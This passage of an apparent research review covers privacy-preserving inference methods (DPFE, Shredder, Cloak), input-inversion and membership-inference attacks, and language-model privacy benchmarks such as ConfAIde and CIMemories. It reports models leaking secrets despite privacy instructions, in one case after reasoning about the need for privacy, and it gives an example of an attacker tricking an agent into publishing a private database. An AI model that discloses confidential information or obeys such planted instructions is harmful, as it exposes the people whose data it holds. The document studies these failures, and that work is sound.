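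Deep Private Feature Extraction (DPFE), by Osia and colleagues, hides an attribute that the developer names in advance. For example, the cloud may need to learn a person's gender from a photograph but not their identity. DPFE splits the network between phone and cloud and inserts an encoder that compresses what the phone sends. It then retrains the whole model with a loss that rewards correct answers about gender, pulls together the encodings of different people, and pushes apart the encodings of the same person. An attacker should then be unable to find clusters of photographs of one person. The phone also adds random noise to each query. DPFE needs training data labeled with the private attribute, so it cannot target attributes the developer did not anticipate.

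Shredder needs no such labels and leaves the network's weights unchanged. It learns the noise in advance:

1. The developer cuts the network in two. The phone's part turns an input into a set of intermediate values, called activations.
2. The developer draws an initial noise value for each activation from a Laplace distribution centered on zero.
3. The cloud's part runs on the noisy activations, and ordinary gradient descent adjusts the noise instead of the weights.
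4. Once accuracy on held-out data is acceptable, the developer fits a Laplace distribution to the learned noise. Shredder saves the distribution and the rank order of the noise values, and discards the values themselves.
5. The process repeats until there are 20 saved distributions.

The loss in step 3, in the survey's notation, is

cross-entropy − λ·Σ|nᵢ|,

where nᵢ is the noise on activation i. The first part grows when noise causes wrong answers, and the second rewards larger noise. A larger λ therefore favors privacy over accuracy.

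For each query, the phone picks one of the 20 distributions, draws new noise from it and arranges the values in the saved order. If the learned noise was (3.2, 4.8, 7.3, 1.5), the largest new value goes third and the smallest goes fourth, so draws of 5.0, −2.1, 0.4 and 1.3 become (0.4, 1.3, 5.0, −2.1). The order matters because some patterns of noise reduce the network's accuracy much less than others.

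Mireshghallah and colleagues measured privacy by how much Shredder reduced mutual information, the average number of bits that the transmitted data reveal about the input. They tested Shredder on six networks and report an average reduction of 74.70% for a 1.58% loss in accuracy. However, the six results in their table average about 72%, and 74.70% is the result for one network. The reductions ranged from 62% on CIFAR-10 to 94% on handwritten digits. Shredder was also 1.79 times as fast over Wi-Fi as running everything in the cloud, because the activations were usually smaller than the original input.

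Cloak works on the input itself, so the provider does not have to split its network. It learns a noise level σᵢ for each pixel by minimizing

−log(average of σᵢ²) + λ·cross-entropy.

In Cloak's loss, λ multiplies the accuracy term, so a larger λ favors accuracy, the opposite of its effect in Shredder. A pixel that can tolerate a lot of noise without changing the answer is unimportant to the task. Cloak replaces these pixels with constants, chosen to suit the classifier, and sends the rest with a little noise. If the provider keeps its model secret, the developer can train a substitute and use it to learn the noise levels.

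On three image datasets, Cloak reduced mutual information by 85.01% with a 1.42% loss in accuracy. Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested it against attackers who tried to detect glasses and black hair in images meant for smile detection. When Cloak suppressed 95.6% of the features, attackers with existing classifiers did little better than guessing, and smile detection accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points. Stopping attackers who retrained on Cloak's images required suppressing 98.3% of the features, which cut smile detection accuracy from 91.8% to 78.9%. The test with retraining matters more, because a cloud company that receives such images every day has plenty of them to retrain on.

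### Why less mutual information is not a guarantee

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when a few people's inputs are completely exposed. For example, if a method sends a blank for 990 of 1,000 equally likely inputs and the original for the other ten, mutual information falls by about 99%, but anyone who sends one of those ten inputs has no privacy.

The number of bits also doesn't show which facts they contain. In Shredder's test on photographs of celebrities, the estimate fell from 28,732 bits to 7,269. The identity classifier in that test had to tell 24 people apart, which takes fewer than five bits, and the remaining 7,269 may or may not include them. The estimates are also uncertain for large inputs. The Cloak paper gives no mutual information figures for its largest images because the software could not estimate them accurately.

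Mireshghallah and colleagues nevertheless describe Shredder as "commensurate with differential privacy" because it uses Laplace noise. This is misleading because Laplace noise provides DP only if its scale is at least the sensitivity divided by ε, and Shredder neither bounds the sensitivity nor sets the scale from it. Rearranging the noise also makes most of it nearly the same each time the phone uses a given distribution. Among 1,000 Laplace values sorted by size, for example, the middle one varies from draw to draw only about 2% as much as a single unsorted value. An attacker who extracted the 20 saved patterns from a phone could try each in turn and subtract most of the noise. Because there are only 20 possible orderings, some noisy activations can also arise from one input and never from another, which is impossible under DP with any finite ε.

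Mireshghallah et al. acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that Shredder targets average privacy and guarantees no particular amount to an individual user, which is the accurate description. Their later patent goes further towards DP, since some of its claims constrain the noise with a privacy budget ε.

### Recovering inputs from split networks

DPFE and Shredder both divide a network between the user and a server. Split learning uses the same division for training. Each user's device runs the layers up to a cut and sends the activations to the server, which finishes the computation and returns gradients for the device's layers. In one version, the final layers also run on the device, so the server receives neither the data nor the labels. Mireshghallah et al. treat split learning as an aid to privacy that needs to be combined with other protection.

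They had good reason for this caution, since He et al. (2019) had shown that a malicious participant in a split network could recover another user's input from the activations. An attacker who knows the device's layers can start with a guess, run it through those layers, compare the result with the activations the user sent, and adjust the guess to reduce the difference. Knowing what typical inputs look like, for example that photographs tend to be smooth, improves the result. Mann and colleagues exclude split networks from their review because such networks offer no security guarantees. Sending fewer activations may not solve the problem, since the positions of the remaining values can also carry information. For this reason, *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) examines the values and the positions separately.

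Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, criticize learned encodings more generally. Researchers had tested most of them against only a few attacks, and later attacks broke many that had seemed safe. They name Mireshghallah's use of mutual information as a measure that makes intuitive sense but has no proven link to a concrete definition of privacy. Their alternative puts a lower limit on an attacker's error. For an encoder that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, they compute

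dFIL = Tr(JᵀJ) / (σ²·d),

where d is the number of input values, J contains the rates at which each output changes with each input, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. An attacker whose guesses are correct on average has a mean squared error of at least 1/dFIL.

An encoder that doubles every input and adds noise with σ = 0.5 has a dFIL of 4/0.25 = 16, so the error is at least 1/16. An attacker who halves the output achieves this minimum. Real attackers also know something about likely inputs, which Maeng and colleagues account for by adding a second term to dFIL. If the inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.25, that term is also 16, and the minimum error falls to 1/32.

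They then set the noise to reach a chosen dFIL and measured the accuracy. At 1/dFIL = 10, a CIFAR-10 classifier that normally scored 92.7% scored 74.4% when the device ran only the first layer, but 91.4% when it ran the layers up to the middle of the network. Stronger privacy with little loss of accuracy therefore requires more computation on the device. DistilBert, a small language model, fell from 91% to about 83% accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences. The limit has three weaknesses: it is an average over inputs, it concerns numerical error rather than whether a person is recognizable, and it failed in one test where the estimate of the attacker's prior knowledge was poor.

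Three of the survey's authors, Singh, Vepakomma and Raskar, later sought privacy guarantees with colleagues. In *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release* (2023), they note that earlier work had judged encodings only by trying to reconstruct the inputs. They start from a network's local Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the encoding can change when the input changes slightly. In Propose-Test-Release, a system proposes a limit on sensitivity, checks privately that the limit holds around the input, and releases a noisy answer only if it does. The noise can then match the actual input instead of the worst possible one. Maeng and colleagues object to a closely related approach in an anonymous 2022 manuscript because it protects only inputs within a certain distance of each other, and it is hard to say what that distance means for a user.

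### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that runs code outsiders can verify. A user can encrypt a query so that only this area can decrypt it, and the model then runs on the decrypted query, without the overhead of HE or SMC. "Privacy in Deep Learning: A Survey" objects that the remote server gains access to the raw data. This is too strong, since the isolation is meant to keep the server's operator out. The survey also makes the sounder objection that attacks such as Meltdown and Spectre have shown that processor flaws can break this isolation.

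Google accepted this risk in its 2026 system for training Gboard models, and the same arrangement could protect queries. Users would then have to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever inspects the program, rather than the cloud company's promises about their data.

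## How the classification carried over to language models

Most of Mireshghallah's later papers are about language models, and there is little direct evidence that the survey shaped them. *Privacy Regularization* (Mireshghallah, Inan et al., 2021) cites it once, in an appendix, for the point that training with DP requires a long and tedious search for good settings. The main text makes the same point without citing the survey. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) and *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) do not cite it, and neither does her 2024 research statement, which has 35 references.

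In the research statement, Mireshghallah divides defenses into DP methods, which assume the worst case, and "task-specific, information-theoretic techniques". This is the survey's division between context-free and context-aware methods in different terms. But she was already working on task-specific methods when she wrote Shredder, which appeared before the survey, so she may already have held this view when she wrote the survey.

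### Hiding the author of a text

*Privacy Regularization* uses the context-aware approach during training. The developer chooses one attribute to hide, which here is the identity of each text's author. A language model predicts the next word from its hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. If the hidden state shows who wrote the text, the model has probably learned something specific to that person. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss to make authors harder to identify.

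In one version, a second network, the discriminator, learns to guess the author from the hidden state. The language model minimizes

cross-entropy − λ·(1/M)·Σ log p_c,

where M is the number of authors and p_c is the probability that the discriminator gives to author c. With two authors, the penalty is 0.69 if the discriminator gives each a probability of 50%, and 1.20 if it gives them 90% and 10%. The even split has the lowest possible penalty. Merely rewarding wrong guesses would not work as well, because a discriminator that gave the true author a probability of zero would reveal the author by elimination.

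The discriminator grows with the number of authors, so the second version has no discriminator. It pushes apart the hidden states of texts by the same author and pulls together those of texts by different authors. DPFE, which the survey describes, does the same with photographs of people. *Privacy Regularization* does not cite DPFE, so the two methods are similar but have no documented link.

To test the penalties, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained small language models on 60,000 samples of corporate email from 100 people and 3 million Reddit samples from 10,000 people. They planted sequences of five random words in each person's text and measured how strongly the models memorized them, comparing models with similar perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word. Both penalties reduced memorization more than DP-SGD did for sequences that occurred more than nine times, and the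 methods performed about equally for rarer ones. DP-SGD made training 16.44 times slower, compared with 1.06 times for the discriminator and 1.80 times for the other penalty. DP-SGD also hurt the five people with the fewest emails more than the five with the most, by 29 points of perplexity, compared with 7 points for the penalties.

This comparison is weaker evidence for the penalties than it looks, because the DP-SGD models had so little noise that their ε was effectively infinite and they had no meaningful privacy guarantee. At an ε of about 7, perplexity rose to 650, compared with 70 to 97 for these models. The experiment shows that the penalties can protect better than weak noise against particular attacks. The penalties have no privacy guarantee of their own, and they were not designed to prevent membership inference.

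Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, also use a training penalty, but the developer does not need to say what is secret. They split the records into random halves and train a reference model on one half. While the target model trains on the other half, each token incurs a penalty proportional to

max(0, log p_target − log p_reference − threshold).

Both models learn common phrases, so these carry no penalty. A phone number that occurs only in the target model's half of the data becomes likely under that model alone, and the penalty then discourages the model from learning it. In tests on student essays and clinical cases, this reduced memorization almost to the level of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness, whereas differential privacy lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

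### Membership inference on language models

In 2022, Mireshghallah and others had used a similar comparison as an attack. Their membership score for a text x, as Mireshghallah gives it in her research statement, is

f(x) = L(x; target) − L(x; reference),

where L is a model's loss on the text. The attacker calls x a member if the score is low enough. Suppose an odd sentence has a loss of 4.0 under the target and 5.5 under the reference, while a common one has a loss of 2.0 under both. A single loss threshold would pick the common sentence. The scores are −1.5 and 0, so the new attack picks the odd one. LiRA corrects for difficulty in the same way but trains many models to do it, and this attack needs only one reference model. A 2023 attack needs none, because it compares the loss on x with the average loss on slightly altered copies of x.

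Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Michael Duan, Mireshghallah and others reported in 2024 that every membership inference attack they tried on pretraining data performed close to random guessing. They gave two reasons: models usually see each pretraining text only once, and texts outside the training set share many phrases with texts inside it.

A third possibility was that the attacks were too weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested this by running LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. LiRA succeeded, but only modestly. In realistic settings, it ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

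Mireshghallah and Li conclude that people have overstated the danger that models will repeat pretraining data word for word. They consider fine-tuning the real risk because it repeats a small dataset many times, and they cite a study in which it raised memorization from 0–5% to 60–75%. The contrast with fine-tuning is well supported, but the membership results don't fully support the conclusion about pretraining, because an attack can fail on the average text while a few texts remain easy to extract. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite earlier work that used only prompts to extract training text, including contact details, from GPT-2 and a commercial chatbot.

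### From the task to social norms

The survey's defenses protect a record or an attribute that the developer can specify. Brown, Lee, Mireshghallah and two colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that private information in language often has no clear boundaries. In their main example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages would leave the secret in Bob's. Bob's question about who will have custody of the children also reveals it, without using the word "divorce".

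Data sanitization, which removes private details before training, works for details with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, but misses most secrets of this kind. DP doesn't require recognizing them, but it gives weaker protection to a secret that appears in many records, as with VaultGemma. Treating everything one person wrote as a single record does not solve this, because other people's messages may still contain that person's secret. Information can also be widely shared without being public. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial documents, for a year before publication, and the contents were sensitive throughout.

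Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text whose writers meant it for public use. Much of the web would not qualify, since people post things for their friends or to expose someone else. Brown and colleagues base this on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flows in keeping with the norms of its social setting. The theory describes a flow by its sender, recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms of sharing. A change in any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

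In the survey, "context" means knowledge of the data and the task, whereas contextual integrity concerns who should learn what, and on what terms. An assistant that writes a user's letters may need to mention a diagnosis to a doctor but not to a landlord. Removing the diagnosis from the assistant's data would leave the doctor's letter without information it needs, so the assistant has to choose what to include in each letter.

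### ConfAIde

Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, tested whether language models make such choices well. They repeat the survey's complaint in a new form, saying that privacy research on language models looked only at training data and overlooked what models receive at inference time. But the survey was concerned with a provider who sees the user's query, while here the danger is that the model's output passes private information to other people. Their benchmark, ConfAIde, has four tiers:

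1. The model rates how sensitive people would consider ten types of information, such as health or a social security number.
2. It rates whether 98 flows, each with a type of information, a recipient and a purpose, would meet people's privacy expectations. A second version turns each flow into a short story.
3. In 270 stories, one person has told another a secret, and the second person has a reason to pass it on to a third, such as wanting to help. The model writes what the second person should say.
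4. The model reads a meeting transcript in which people discuss a secret about a colleague who joins later. It then writes a summary for everyone and a list of tasks for that colleague. Both should include a public fact, such as a deadline, and leave out the secret.

The best-known results, 39% for GPT-4 and 57% for ChatGPT, are for the meeting summaries in the fourth tier, averaged over ten runs. The task lists had 29% and 38%. Mireshghallah's talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (2025) instead gives 22% for GPT-4 and 95% for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. These correspond to the third tier, where the paper has 22% and 93%. In the third tier, a story counts as a failure if even one of ten runs reveals the secret. By that stricter measure, GPT-4 failed on 80% of the meetings.

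The models revealed these secrets even though the prompts told them to protect privacy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. In 51% of the third-tier failures the researchers examined, ChatGPT's reasoning mentioned the need for privacy, but its answer still revealed the secret.

The abstract describes the 39% and 57% as disclosures in contexts where humans would not disclose. But the researchers did not collect human judgments for the fourth tier, because they had designed the meetings so that disclosure was clearly wrong. That assumption is reasonable, since the speakers say the information should stay between them. A larger limitation is that there were only 20 meetings, all written by GPT-4.

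### When an assistant remembers

ConfAIde gives the model one or two pieces of information at a time, whereas CIMemories tests assistants that remember many facts from earlier conversations. It has ten invented users, each with about 147 facts and about 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan. GPT-5 labeled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy. CIMemories kept a label only if the answers were unanimous. DeepSeek-R1 checked which facts appeared in the assistants' messages.

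The violation rate is the share of facts that a model reveals at least once in a task where it should withhold them. For GPT-5, it was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks with one response each. With five responses per task, it reached 25.1%. The rate can only rise as tasks accumulate, so the increase does not mean that the model became more likely to leak facts. It does reflect a long-term user's cumulative risk, since nobody can take back a disclosure. If every fact had the same chance of leaking each time, five responses per task would have raised the rate from 9.6% to about 40%. The observed 25.1% suggests that some facts leaked repeatedly while others rarely did.

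Mireshghallah and colleagues also measured completeness, the share of necessary facts that a model included. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but included only 44% of the necessary facts. Stricter privacy instructions to GPT-5 reduced both violations and completeness. The trade-off is weaker when comparing different models. Qwen-3 32B and GPT-5 had almost the same completeness, about 57%, but Qwen's violation rate was 69.1%.

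GPT-5 supplied the benchmark's labels and was also tested on it, which may have favored GPT-5 in the results. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many of the remembered facts make sense only when read together and that much of the released dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

*PiSAs* (2026) tested groups of AI agents running a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol. It used a different benchmark, so its percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones. Giving the agents both private and shared memory made their work 14 to 25 percentage points more complete. It also increased how often information became visible where it should not have been, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy instructions. With the strictest instructions, inappropriate sharing in messages between agents fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, so the problem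 had largely moved from messages to memory.

### Do these tests measure contextual integrity?

*Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) argues that researchers have adopted the theory's terms but not its substance. It reviews nine works, including ConfAIde, against four principles: privacy is appropriate flow, social norms determine what is appropriate, a flow has five parameters, and a flow that breaks a norm needs an ethical assessment before anyone condemns it. It argues that ConfAIde still sorts information into private and public, which the theory rejects. It also objects that ConfAIde builds a "context" from a few details of a scenario, whereas for Nissenbaum a context is a sphere of social life, such as medicine or education, with its own roles, purposes and values.

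The objection is fair as a point about theory, but it affects some results more than others. In the ConfAIde meetings, the speakers explicitly agree to keep something from a colleague, and sending it to that colleague would be wrong on almost any account of privacy. The objection applies more strongly to CIMemories, which appeared after the critique. Its tasks specify a recipient and a purpose but not the terms of sharing, such as confidentiality, and its labels come from a model imitating individual attitudes instead of from established norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say that these faults do not make the existing work obsolete.

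### Will better models fix the problem?

Mireshghallah, in *From Black and White to Gray*, argues that scaling will not solve contextual privacy. Leading models have improved rapidly at mathematics and coding, but she calls their results on the fourth tier of ConfAIde "basically flat". She says this is because a program can check a proof or run code, whereas the right disclosure depends on the people involved and on consequences that may take years to appear.

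Her own results are more mixed. In the talk where she repeats this argument, she also reports the fall from 95% to 22% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the CIMemories experiments, the benefits of larger models leveled off, but a reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B committed fewer violations than the ordinary version with almost no loss of completeness.

Training specifically for contextual integrity has also helped. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere used reinforcement learning to reward a model for completing a task with appropriate information and penalize it for revealing anything else. The training used only 700 synthetic examples, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026). Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives results on PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark of assistants' actions. Leakage fell from 52.9% to 33.9% for Qwen2.5-14B,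 while helpfulness fell from 2.37 to 2.30 out of 3. Two other models improved by similar amounts, but Llama-3.1-8B did not improve.

The gains were smaller when information accumulated. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on CIMemories and found a violation rate of about 26% after 48 tasks, or 21% when the model was trained with the same reinforcement learning method. A newer training method, SELFCI, kept the rate below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless-looking fine-tuning, for example to make a model more helpful, can lead it to share remembered details where they do not belong.

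Mireshghallah's claim is therefore plausible if it means that training for mathematics and code will not by itself produce good privacy judgment. The CIMemories paper suggests rewarding models for respecting contextual integrity. The stronger claim that models cannot learn such judgment would conflict with the SELFCI result, although nobody has yet shown the same improvement in the largest models.

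### Five kinds of incident

Mireshghallah and Li propose a new classification of privacy incidents for language models and estimate how much research each kind receives. The third column below gives the closest threat in the 2020 survey.

| Incident | Example | Closest threat in the survey | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage | A model repeats a passage it trained on | Indirect exposure, especially membership inference | 48.4% |
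| Direct chat leakage | A breach exposes stored conversations | Direct exposure | 43.6% |
| Indirect attribute inference | A chatbot works out where someone took a photograph | Model inversion, loosely | 5.8% |
| Indirect chat and context leakage | An attacker tricks an agent into publishing a private database | None | 2.0% |
| Direct attribute aggregation | A search agent finds the name of a stranger's cat, which may answer a password-recovery question | None | 0.2% |

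The words "direct" and "indirect" are still used for language models, but their meanings have changed. The survey's indirect exposure covers only data that an attacker infers, whereas in indirect context leakage someone may read the data itself in the model's output. The last three rows also include harm to people who never used the model and whose data was never in the training set.

To calculate the shares, Mireshghallah and Li collected papers published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and security. GPT-4.1 identified 1,322 of them as papers on AI privacy and assigned each to an incident type. The researchers checked a sample of 50 assignments and found 96% correct.

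That accuracy is enough to show that the first two types dominate, but not to measure the smallest ones. An error rate of 4% would mean about 53 misplaced papers, while context leakage accounts for only about 26 papers and aggregation for about 3. A sample of 50 would typically include only one paper on context leakage. The ten-year window may also exaggerate recent neglect, since few researchers could have studied chatbot agents in 2016. Paper counts cannot show which incidents harm the most people.

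The count also cannot settle the survey's claim that researchers had neglected the inference phase, because its categories do not separate training from inference. The 43.6% includes private training, such as federated learning, and private inference, such as encrypted queries, along with homomorphic encryption for either stage. DP training is in the 48.4%. Some work on hiding attributes in the data that users send, which is the purpose of DPFE, is counted under attribute inference. Testing the claim would require sorting the papers by the stage they protect and counting only those published by 2020.
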